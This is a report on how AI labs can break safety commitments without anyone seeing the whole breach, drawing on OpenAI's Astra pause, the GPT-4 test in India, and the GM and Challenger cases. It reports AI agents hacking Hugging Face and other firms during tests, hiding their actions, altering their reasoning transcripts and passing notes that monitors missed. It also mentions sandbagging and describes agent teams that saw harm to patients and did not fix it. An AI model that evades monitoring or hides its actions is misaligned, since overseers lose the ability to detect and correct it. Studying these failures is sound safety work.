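A model can become more dangerous without much change in the total computing power used to train it. OpenAI gave this as a reason for frequent testing when it updated its Preparedness Framework, saying that advances in reasoning sometimes let it improve models without a major new training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the legal thresholds for computing power, while the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them. A single model could therefore be well past one of the company's thresholds and short of another.

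Whether a model has passed a capability threshold depends at least on its test scores, how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities, and how much more training it has had since the test. A lab might promise, for example, to stop training any model that can complete 60 percent of a set of hacking exercises.

- The evaluators test a copy saved on the 1st, which completes 48 percent.
- A tools team finds that better software raises an older model's score by 8 points.
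- The training team has continued since the 1st, and its records of earlier models suggest that this much extra training adds about 6 points.

All three teams' figures are accurate. If the gains add up, today's model would score about 62 percent with the better tools, and the lab should have stopped training. No two teams could have worked this out, because the evaluators would reach only 56 percent by adding the tools team's figure to their own, and 54 percent by adding the training team's.

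Operations add up exactly, but these gains may not. The better tools might help the newer model less than they helped the old one, perhaps because it has learned to do without them. The pooled facts give the lab a strong reason to run the test again, but they don't prove that the model has crossed the threshold. A new score of 63 percent would prove that it has, but not on which day it did.

Whether the lab is in breach depends on the wording of its promise. If it promised to stop once a model *has* the capability, it may already be in breach, but if it promised to stop once a test *shows* the capability, it won't be in breach until the evaluators get a score of 60 percent and training continues anyway. Under the second wording, an investigator should also ask how often the lab promised to test.

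OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses some of this. It aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities", during development as well as before release. Its Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to a model equipped with tools, so a low score without tools is weak evidence that the model is below the threshold. The framework also covers sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a test than it would in real conditions. In that case, testers should either find a testing method that overcomes this or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's capabilities.

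One of the framework's thresholds could hardly be tested by a single team. The framework treats AI self-improvement as Critical if, among other possibilities, a model brings about a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. No set of exercises measures that, so somebody would have to compare the pace of work across the company with its pace in 2024 and judge how much of the difference is due to the model.

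### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then unreleased. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI based its conclusion on experts' assessments and on tests from the previous few days, which showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. It had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below Critical.

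OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September, 25 days later, that after more testing the company believed Astra met the threshold, which is a stronger finding than "cannot rule out". Astra had a perfect score on a public test of attack-building, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and it had experts assess the model on a protected browser and operating system. The published results come from a version with special access for cybersecurity work, not the one ordinary users would get. Someone who knew only how the ordinary version performed might have rated the model lower.

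OpenAI stopped different things for different lengths of time, though news reports described a two-week pause. Before the Astra finding, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had responded by immediately pausing the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

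OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. During the pause, the company strengthened its research environments, tested them by attacking them, and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to gather evidence about the models' behaviour. It restarted the large run on 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

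From 7 August, OpenAI paused any internal activity involving Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluations met them, but a significant number of workloads had not yet been moved to more secure environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said this was the first time the company had paused parts of development over safety concerns, and noted that the framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. OpenAI therefore acted on the threshold before it was sure the model had reached it, and nothing in its posts indicates a breach.

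A verifier would still need more information than the posts give. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security standards suited to the Critical level. OpenAI let some Astra work continue under stricter controls. Whether that complied with the rule depends on when the company specified those standards and whether "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger the rule. The posts also don't give the dates of the two-week pause, although *Path to Astra* places it after the Hugging Face incident.

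### What the decision required people to know

A fairly small group could make the finding about Astra. Evaluators and experts supplied the evidence, and under the framework the company's leadership decides, with advice from its safety group and oversight from a board committee. Acting on the finding required much wider knowledge. To pause every Astra activity that fell short of the new requirements, OpenAI needed a complete list of Astra activities, including training runs, evaluations and any agents staff were using. For each one, somebody had to know whether it could execute code, which tools and networks it could reach, and what monitoring covered it. If the list had missed a job, its owners could have continued it in good faith while the company believed it had stopped.

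Monitoring data couldn't have supplied the whole list. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal deployment of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run that used tools. For the unmonitored runs, the company presumably had to rely on the teams that ran them, which may be one reason it reviewed workloads individually.

OpenAI's new rules depend on knowing which model each job uses. They require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools that involve models at least as capable as Sol, and of every use of Astra with tools. A team that knows its model only by a code name can't tell whether those rules apply. An investigator could also look for the computing power that monitoring uses, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 percent of that used by the inference being monitored, and ask about any Astra job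 with tools that lacks it.

If the new system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it automatically alerts the safety, security and research teams at once, so no team has to guess that the others hold facts it lacks. The teams are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Publishing the finding probably helped too. Before 7 August, an engineer running an Astra job may not have known the model was near a threshold. Afterwards, anyone at the company could read that Astra work had to meet stricter controls or stop, and could compare that with the job they were working on.

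## Using a model before its safety review is finished

A lab that stays below every threshold can still break a promise by letting staff, partners or the public use a model before its safety review is finished. In the best-documented case, in 2022, Microsoft tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board.

### From training to release

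After training, a model usually goes through five steps. Evaluators run safety tests on a saved copy and write an assessment of the results. Someone with authority then approves the model, perhaps with conditions. Staff or partner companies get access, and finally the lab releases the model more widely.

These steps can follow each other closely. OpenAI's testers had about a week to test GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. An OpenAI representative told reporters, in an account the Sun Journal carried, that the team began dry runs a few weeks ahead and booked human evaluators in different cities so that testing could start as soon as the model arrived. The team also warned OpenAI's then-new internal safety group. Because time was short, the representative had agreed on a fallback plan with leaders including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming,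 OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

The plan was sensible, but it left two versions with the same name as candidates for one launch. The engineers who published the model could follow the plan only if they knew which version the testers had cleared.

A permissions tool typically checks whether the person granting access to a model has the right to do so, not whether the evaluators have finished their safety report, which sits in another system. A lab can connect the two systems, for instance by making its servers refuse any model file whose hash isn't on a list of approved hashes. Without such a connection, people have to remember to wait for the review before granting access.

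Some people also have to use a model before anyone approves it, because testing a model means using it. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz describes probing GPT-4 for weaknesses as an outside tester before its release. A promise that nobody will use a model until its review ends therefore needs an exception for testers, and how much the promise restricts depends on who counts as a tester.

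### Where the order can fail

A pilot (a small trial with real users) can put a model into use before its safety review is finished, without anyone intending it. Suppose a lab's search team tries a new model on 1 percent of its 10 million users. The team regards this as an experiment, and the evaluators, who receive the results, regard it as more test data. Neither calls it a release, but 100,000 members of the public are using a model whose review is unfinished. An investigator can ask whether anyone outside the testing team relied on the model's answers, regardless of what the teams called the trial.

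When a partner company tests the model, the relevant facts are split between two companies. The developer's staff can see their own launch calendar, but perhaps not the partner's experiments. The partner's engineers may assume that the developer finished checking the model before sharing it. If a contract requires a joint review first, the lawyers and executives who know about that requirement may see neither the calendar nor the experiments.

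Teams can also keep relying on an approval after the model has changed. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company describes in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, allows it to deploy a low-risk or medium-risk model with appropriate safeguards, but requires further review and mitigations before it deploys a high-risk or critical-risk model. Suppose a model is rated medium-risk in March, and an update in April would raise the rating to high. The product team has the March rating on file and installs the update as routine maintenance. The training team knows how much the model has improved, but may not know that the rating determines whether it needs another review.

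Even people who agree on the dates may disagree about whether the review was late, because "deployment" has several meanings. Suppose the infrastructure team loads a model onto the company's servers on the 3rd, staff start using it on the 10th, the review ends on the 17th, and customers get access on the 24th. If deployment means customer access, the lab finished its review a week early. If it means staff use, the review was a week late, and if it means loading the model onto the servers, it was two weeks late. A spokesperson who means customer access and an engineer who means staff use can therefore both speak in good faith when the spokesperson says the lab reviewed the model before deploying it and the engineer reports a breach.

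### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft told the British government that it and OpenAI had set up the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. It said the companies had defined capability thresholds that trigger a review of a model before its "first release or downstream deployment", and had applied this process to several models, including GPT-4. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* dates Microsoft's statement to October 2023, roughly a year after the India test, so the rule may have been worded differently in 2022. Still, a partner's trial with real search users seems to fit any ordinary reading of "downstream deployment". The claim that the companies reviewed GPT-4 is also vague, since it could be true of the model's main launch in 2023 but false of the India test.

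The fullest account of the test comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for the New Yorker in April 2026. They drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the documents include memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later left OpenAI to found their own AI companies. Amodei left before 2022, so his memos can't be first-hand evidence about India. The best evidence that the test took place is that Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. Microsoft had the records and little to gain from the admission.

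The test may have left a public trace at the time. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Gupta wrote that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude and had said "you are irrelevant and doomed". Gupta could see the chatbot's behaviour, but presumably not which model was behind it. Ben Schmidt, who drew attention to the post three months later, thought that the Microsoft representative who answered it had "no idea what's going on". Fortune, which published Mollman's article, couldn't confirm that the exchange was authentic, and nothing in the exchange establishes that GPT-4 wrote the chatbot's replies.

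The code name Sydney makes this harder to settle. In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson described Sydney as an old name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020, before the joint board's review process existed. If Microsoft later put GPT-4 into the same trial, the Bing engineers may have seen a routine update to a two-year-old experiment, while anyone at OpenAI would have seen the first public use of an important new model that needed a review. This is only a guess.

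The accounts together give this sequence:

| When | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Microsoft starts testing Sydney in India on earlier models | Microsoft |
| 2021 | The companies establish the joint board's review process | Both companies |
| 2022 | Microsoft tests GPT-4 through Bing in India without the board's clearance | Staff at Microsoft and, by Madhyamam's account, people at OpenAI who had advised against it |
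| 23 November 2022 | Gupta complains about Sydney | Gupta and a support representative, probably without knowing the model |
| Winter 2022 | Altman briefs OpenAI's directors on safety approvals and doesn't mention India | Accounts conflict on whether Altman knew |
| After a board meeting | An employee tells one director, Tasha McCauley, about the test | The employee and McCauley |
| Later | Another director, Helen Toner, finds that the joint board had not approved everything Altman said it had | Toner |
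| Later still | Microsoft denies using GPT-4 in the India tests, then confirms it | The public |

The accounts conflict most over what OpenAI's leaders knew. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised Microsoft against the test, but also that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. These can both be true if the advice came from staff who didn't tell the leadership, or if OpenAI never heard that Microsoft had gone ahead. The advice may also have concerned something else. Digital Trends describes warnings that OpenAI gave Microsoft before the public launch of Bing's chatbot in 2023, and a retelling could easily have confused those with advice about the test. A summary of *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that Altman "failed to tell" the board about the test, which implies that he knew about it.

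How to judge Altman depends a good deal on whether he had heard about India when he briefed the directors. If he had, he kept a relevant fact from the people whose job was to oversee him; otherwise, his silence was an ordinary result of information being split across teams. None of these accounts includes the date he found out, which would do more to settle the question than further description of his character.

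Microsoft's denial also has two possible explanations. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4. He may have relied on a product team that thought of the trial as "Sydney" and gave an honest but wrong answer. Or someone at Microsoft may have known the truth and chosen not to say it.

The test is only a partial example of a breach that nobody could see whole. If OpenAI did advise against it, whoever went ahead at Microsoft knew that real users were getting a new model and probably knew that the joint board hadn't cleared it, which together made up the whole breach. OpenAI's directors, who could have objected, didn't have the full picture, and neither did the users. There is no evidence that anyone divided the work to keep colleagues from noticing. Jacob Hilton, a researcher whom Farrow and Marantz interviewed, recalled that the incident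 was "kind of completely ignored", which suggests that a number of people at OpenAI knew about it by then.

### Three features and one approval

A second problem with Altman's briefing in the winter of 2022 better shows how a director can detect a breach. He told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and learned that the committee had approved only one.

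She could check this claim because it named a body, a decision and three features. Altman had made no claim about the India test, so she had nothing comparable to check. McCauley heard of the test only because an employee chose to mention it. To catch omissions as well, a director would have to request something broader, such as a list of everyone outside OpenAI who had used GPT-4, and compare it with the committee's approvals.

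The three enhancements also show how an approval can seem to cover more than it does. An engineer who knew that the committee was reviewing GPT-4, and heard that one new feature had passed, might reasonably assume the others had too. Altman could have made the same mistake. Toner's discovery shows that what he told the board was wrong, but not why.

A year later, a similar dispute arose over GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of the model. Windows Central, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes a screenshot of a Slack exchange in which Altman indicated that OpenAI's lawyers thought GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the joint board's review. OpenAI's lead counsel contradicted this. In May 2026, Murati testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new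 model to skip a safety board, and that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth.

These are probably two accounts of one episode, and the screenshot reportedly came from Murati's own Slack, so they aren't independent evidence. The lawyer's contradiction is more valuable. Murati knew what Altman had told her, and the lawyer knew what advice the legal team had given, but neither fact alone showed that anything was wrong. They found the discrepancy in one conversation, which Murati could start because she knew from Altman's statement whom to ask.

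McCauley also testified at the trial that Altman had misled others about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, and she described a "culture of lying", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which reproduces a Business Insider report. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, alleged in a question that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The expert who answered, David Schizer of Columbia Law School, had to assume that the allegation was true.

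Schizer's answer is still useful because, as Piedmont Exedra reports, he said that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The promise to finish a safety review first is meant to ensure that somebody finds out how dangerous a model is before people start using it, so a lab that skips the review breaks the promise even if the model is harmless. The directors don't seem to have regarded the early models as a great danger. Toner testified that when they fired Altman in November 2023, their main worry was his leadership and his relations with investors, rather than the safety of ChatGPT.

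The directors had poor information in general. According to the Daily Journal, Toner said in her deposition that they learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, and that she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things". Labenz found before GPT-4's release that the board had not tried the model and did not know how easily users could get around its safeguards. A board that doesn't know when use of a model began can't notice that the review came too late. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the company eventually eliminated both of its long-term safety teams. That presumably left fewer people whose job was to connect such facts.

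Altman's lawyers have answered in general terms, accusing Molo in a brief of presenting "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during Altman's cross-examination, according to Tech Brew. In an earlier comment to the New Yorker, which Tech Brew quotes, Altman said that his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety. That remark partly explains his priorities but doesn't address India or the three enhancements. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reports. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the outcome neither confirms nor refutes what the witnesses said about safety reviews.

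### Use that stays inside the company

Bing's users in India could complain on a public forum, but when a lab's own employees use a model, no customer, partner or product announcement leaves a public trace.

Rules written for products may not cover this kind of use. The joint board's trigger, "first release or downstream deployment", doesn't clearly include a developer's staff using their own model. A commitment to review models before internal deployment has to define when that deployment begins. Researchers normally try out saved copies during training, so a rule that takes effect when training ends would miss some of the earliest use, and one that covers every saved copy would need constant exceptions.

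Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argued at a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026 that labs take too little care when they use models before safety review is finished (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought that switching off safeguards against hacking and doing too little adversarial testing may have contributed to some recent incidents, but he didn't name any.

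The day before, Chan and Manning had published a paper about the risk that AI could speed up its own development. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper concerns a future risk, and co-writing it did not mean endorsing what Chan and Manning said at the briefing.

Both labs had already admitted part of what Chan described. OpenAI said that it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that its Claude models hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring and classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests or answers) used on the public versions. These admissions support Chan's claim for tests of hacking ability, where evaluators have a good reason to remove safeguards, which is to measure what a model can do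 without them. They provide much less evidence about the models that staff use for everyday work.

These incidents also show a weakness in any rule about the order of steps. The models were still in testing, the first of the five steps, so a lab could have kept a promise to finish its review before deployment and still have harmed outsiders. Every such promise needs an exception for testing, but here the exception covered the most dangerous use. To close that gap, a commitment would have to set conditions for the tests themselves, such as which networks a model can reach while its safeguards are off.

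Chan also questioned whether the evaluations labs publish before a release represent how they have used the model. Comparing file hashes wouldn't reveal a discrepancy, because monitoring and classifiers are usually separate software that runs alongside a model. The model in the report and the model in use can have the same hash even if only one has safeguards.

Suppose a lab approves a new model for staff use on condition that monitoring stays on. The evaluators get an exemption for a test that ends on the 5th. The infrastructure team never hears that the test is over and leaves the unmonitored copy running. On the 12th, a research team finds that this copy responds faster and starts using it for ordinary work. The evaluators know when their exemption ended, the infrastructure team knows that the copy has no monitoring, and the researchers know what they are using it for, but no team sees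 anything wrong in what it has done itself. An employee who wanted to check could ask which copy they were using, what safeguards it had, and whether the approval covered their kind of work.

The reviewers may also have trouble reading their own records. Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide what they had done and modify the transcripts of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". According to Gioino, the agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the break-in, and OpenAI's report showed that its monitoring had not flagged what they were doing. The public learned of the attack in July, when Hugging Face disclosed it.

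## Why people who hold the pieces seldom put them together

An employee who has one piece could often find the rest by asking a colleague or two. In the Heron example, a ten-minute meeting of the three teams could establish the breach. But psychologists have been testing groups on much the same task of putting pieces together since the 1980s, and most groups fail, even when everyone is honest and sits at the same table.

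### Groups that discuss what they already share

Psychologists call a group task a hidden profile when the facts as a whole favour one answer but the facts each member holds favour another. The group therefore has to share what individual members know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good qualities, four neutral ones and four bad ones. B and C each had four good qualities and four bad ones. When every member had read all of this, 83 percent of the groups chose A.

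Stasser and Titus split the same facts among the members of other groups. Each member read about all four of A's bad qualities but only two of the eight good ones, a different two for each member. Together the members still had the complete profile, and the researchers had warned them that the others might have information they lacked. Only 18 percent of these 38 groups chose A.

Discussion tended to strengthen the mistaken preference for B. In groups where each member had read about all of B's good qualities and just one of the bad ones, 61 percent of members preferred B before the discussion and 75 percent did afterwards. Members left the discussion remembering more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all known at the start. Seven groups whose facts were divided among members did choose A, but each included at least two people who had favoured A from the beginning, so pooling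 facts may not have decided the choice even in those groups.

A fact that one person knows is less likely to come up in discussion than a fact everyone knows, partly because only one person can mention it. Suppose each member of a four-person group has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent, while a fact that only one knows comes up 30 percent of the time. If the answer depends on three facts, each known to a different person, as in the Heron example, the chance that all three come up is 0.3³, or less than 3 percent. Stasser and Titus add that people usually argue for the option they already prefer, which makes facts against it even less likely to come up.

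In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups whose members each held only some of the facts were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Later experiments suggest that almost half of groups would still miss the answer even after sharing everything, because people judge new facts by the preference they arrived with.

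Putting the pieces together is in some ways harder at an AI lab than it was for the students. They knew what question they had to answer, and the researchers had put everyone who could help in one room. At a lab, perhaps nobody has asked whether the company kept its promise, and the people who could answer may never meet. Employees may also have something to lose by speaking, which the students did not.

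In other ways, putting the pieces together is easier in a lab. Stasser and Titus studied questions of judgment, which have no agreed method for proving an answer right. In a lab, there is little to argue about once somebody writes two dates and the identity of a model side by side. Lab staff also have weeks instead of minutes, written records, and some idea of who works on what. The eightfold figure therefore probably doesn't apply to labs, though staff there probably also tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

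### The part number General Motors didn't change

In 2014, General Motors recalled the Chevrolet Cobalt and some of its other small cars because their ignition switch turned too easily. A bump from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position, which stalled the engine and kept the airbags from deploying in a crash. GM's engineers had seen a Cobalt stall this way by 2004, ten years before the recall, and the company later linked the switch to more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

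GM's board hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why. His firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. His Senate testimony (Valukas, 2014, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*) shows how the company had divided the relevant facts.

The engineers who looked into the stalling in 2004 and 2005 knew that the key could slip into the Accessory position. They didn't know that this disabled the airbags, although somebody at GM presumably did, since the company had designed the cars. The Los Angeles Times' *GM inquiry into defective ignition switch draws fire* (2014) reports that some engineers believed the airbags would still work. The engineers therefore treated stalling as an inconvenience, and one committee after another debated whether a repair was worth the cost.

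Other staff knew about the airbags. In 2007 John Sprague, an engineer who worked with GM's liability lawyers, began tracking crashes in which Cobalt airbags had failed. He suspected a link to the ignition. According to CBS News, he also noticed that the failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether GM had changed the switch.

Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer who approved the Cobalt's original ignition switch although it fell far below the company's specification, authorised a stronger one in 2006 and kept the same part number. Anyone who looked up the part would therefore conclude that every Cobalt had the same switch. A chronology published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) dates the approval to 26 April 2006 but lists the date the new switch entered production as unknown. When colleagues asked DeGiorgio, he denied having changed the switch, and he has since said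 that he doesn't remember doing so. According to Insurance Journal (2014), engineers in other departments were copied on emails about the new part but didn't take in what they meant.

People outside GM put the pieces together sooner. MPR News reports that a state trooper connected the switch with the airbags in 2007, in a report that sat unread in GM's files. GM's own staff took until 2009 to see that the airbags depended on the car's power mode. They did not understand that the switch had been changed until an expert working for a dead driver's family took two switches apart and compared them in 2013. GM took another ten months to issue the recall.

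GM used one part number for two different switches, which caused the reverse of the trouble with Heron, a second name for one model. Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014) quotes Valukas's conclusion that investigators would very probably have finished much sooner if they had known that the switch had changed. They did have a clue, because the crash data differed sharply between older and newer cars with supposedly identical switches. At a lab, a similar clue might be a coding assistant that improves overnight while its version number stays the same. Comparing the hashes of the two model files would then show whether the model had changed, as the family's expert's comparison did for the switches.

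Scattered facts were only part of the reason for the delay. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016) records a June 2014 hearing at which members read out two phrases from Valukas's report. The "GM salute" meant crossing one's arms and pointing at other people to show that the problem was theirs. The "GM nod" meant agreeing to a plan in a meeting with no intention of carrying it out. One employee, Oakley, told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. The executives who could have demanded answers "did not know questions needed to be asked", according to the report (quoted in GM Authority, 2014).

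Valukas testified under oath that he had found no evidence of anyone deliberately withholding what they considered safety information about the Cobalt. His testimony should be treated with caution because he chaired a law firm that already worked for GM. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) accused him of building "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and of leaving out documents in which senior managers treated stalling as a safety defect. The U.S. Department of Justice later gave a different account of the last two years before the recall, alleging that by the spring of 2012 some GM staff had connected the switch with the airbags, and that the company then deceived consumers and kept the connection from its regulator. GM admitted the failure to disclose in a 2015 settlement, which *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture* summarises.

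Knowledge at GM was scattered at first, but some people eventually put the pieces together while the company kept quiet. Whether GM's staff "knew" therefore depends on the year, and the same could be true of a lab whose breach lasts for months.

### Structural secrecy at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings should have contained it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

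The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose to study the Challenger disaster because it seemed a likely case of corporate misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls expecting to find "amoral, calculating managers". Documents in the National Archives instead showed her that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it.

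Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy to explain how so many people could miss the danger. In a chapter for a NASA volume (2006), she defines it as the way an organisation's structure conceals the seriousness of a problem from those responsible for oversight. This can happen even when nobody is hiding anything.

NASA engineers first saw hot gas erode an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight. The design didn't allow for any erosion, but they studied the damage, calculated that the seal could tolerate more, and accepted the erosion. Each acceptance became a precedent for the next, a process that Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. The engineers' conclusion that the risk was acceptable went up through a four-level review before every launch. Senior administrators depended on the project's engineers for their analysis, so they had no independent way to test that conclusion.

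NASA's safety staff were badly placed to object. They heard about a problem only if the engineers had classed it as serious, and they couldn't run their own tests because their funding and authority came from the organisation they were checking. NASA's list of critical items was also so long that each entry looked less alarming.

Details of a safety evaluation could get lost in the same way. Suppose a lab's evaluators report that a model scored 58 percent against a limit of 60, and that one of the harder exercises crashed before it finished. Their department's summary records only that the result was below the limit. The launch checklist has just one box for the safety evaluation, and somebody ticks it. Each step is defensible, but the director who approves the launch never learns about the crash. Someone would have to compare the evaluators' report with the checklist to discover the omission.

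On the evening before Challenger's launch, 34 people in three places held a teleconference about the cold weather. Nobody told NASA's safety representatives about it, and some people on the call who had useful information didn't feel entitled to speak. Managers normally required engineers to show that a launch was safe, but this time they wanted proof that it was unsafe, which the engineers couldn't give.

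In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan concludes that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. According to Newswise, she attributes the fatal error to conformity to the rules rather than to intentional wrongdoing, broken safety rules or conspiracy. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had put more blame on individual managers and on what it called a communication failure.

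The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's emphasis on structure. A piece of foam struck the wing during launch, and this time videos of the strike circulated throughout NASA. Staff had 16 days to act before the shuttle returned. Engineers asked for satellite images of the damage, but managers blocked the requests for not following the proper procedure. The Challenger commission had recommended a safety office at headquarters with direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office without that authority, and the local safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw.

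Neither accident matches the Heron example exactly. The Thiokol engineers understood the danger well enough to oppose the launch, so the problem was mainly getting anyone with power to accept what the facts meant, rather than putting the facts together. Vaughan's argument establishes that a failure like this can happen without a conspiracy, not that it usually does. The GM case involved both honest confusion and a failure to disclose.

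### Teams of AI agents

AI agents now do much of the labs' own work, so they may hold some of the pieces of a future breach. An agent can have the facts it needs to notice a problem and still leave it to another agent. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility in people, where someone who would act if alone holds back when others could act instead. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it happens in teams of Claude models.

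In one experiment, researchers gave the same programming job either to one agent or to a team, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coders who couldn't message one another. One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and meeting the cost limit.

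Teams chose savings more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A lab therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone, or from how the same team did on another task.

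To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, discovered that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Averaged across models, a single agent caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than a team. Adjusting for testing reduced the difference to 18.4 points, adding discovery reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempted fixes reduced it to 3.9. The last step removed more than half of the original gap. It seems that many teams saw the harm but failed to act on it, though the order of the adjustments affects how much each step appears to explain.

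The same calculation shows how some of the remedies worked on the sepsis task:

| Change from the ordinary team | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in place of the team | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 62% |

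The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change anyone's files. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work, and it set out what the finished program had to achieve. The document hardly affected whether agents tested the program or discovered harm, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts. Using the lead and the document together worked most reliably, although for one model this only partly closed the gap on the news task.

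The remedies that failed on the sepsis task resemble ordinary company policies. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system didn't help either, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. Making everyone responsible apparently left each agent free to assume that another would act, much as the GM salute did among people.

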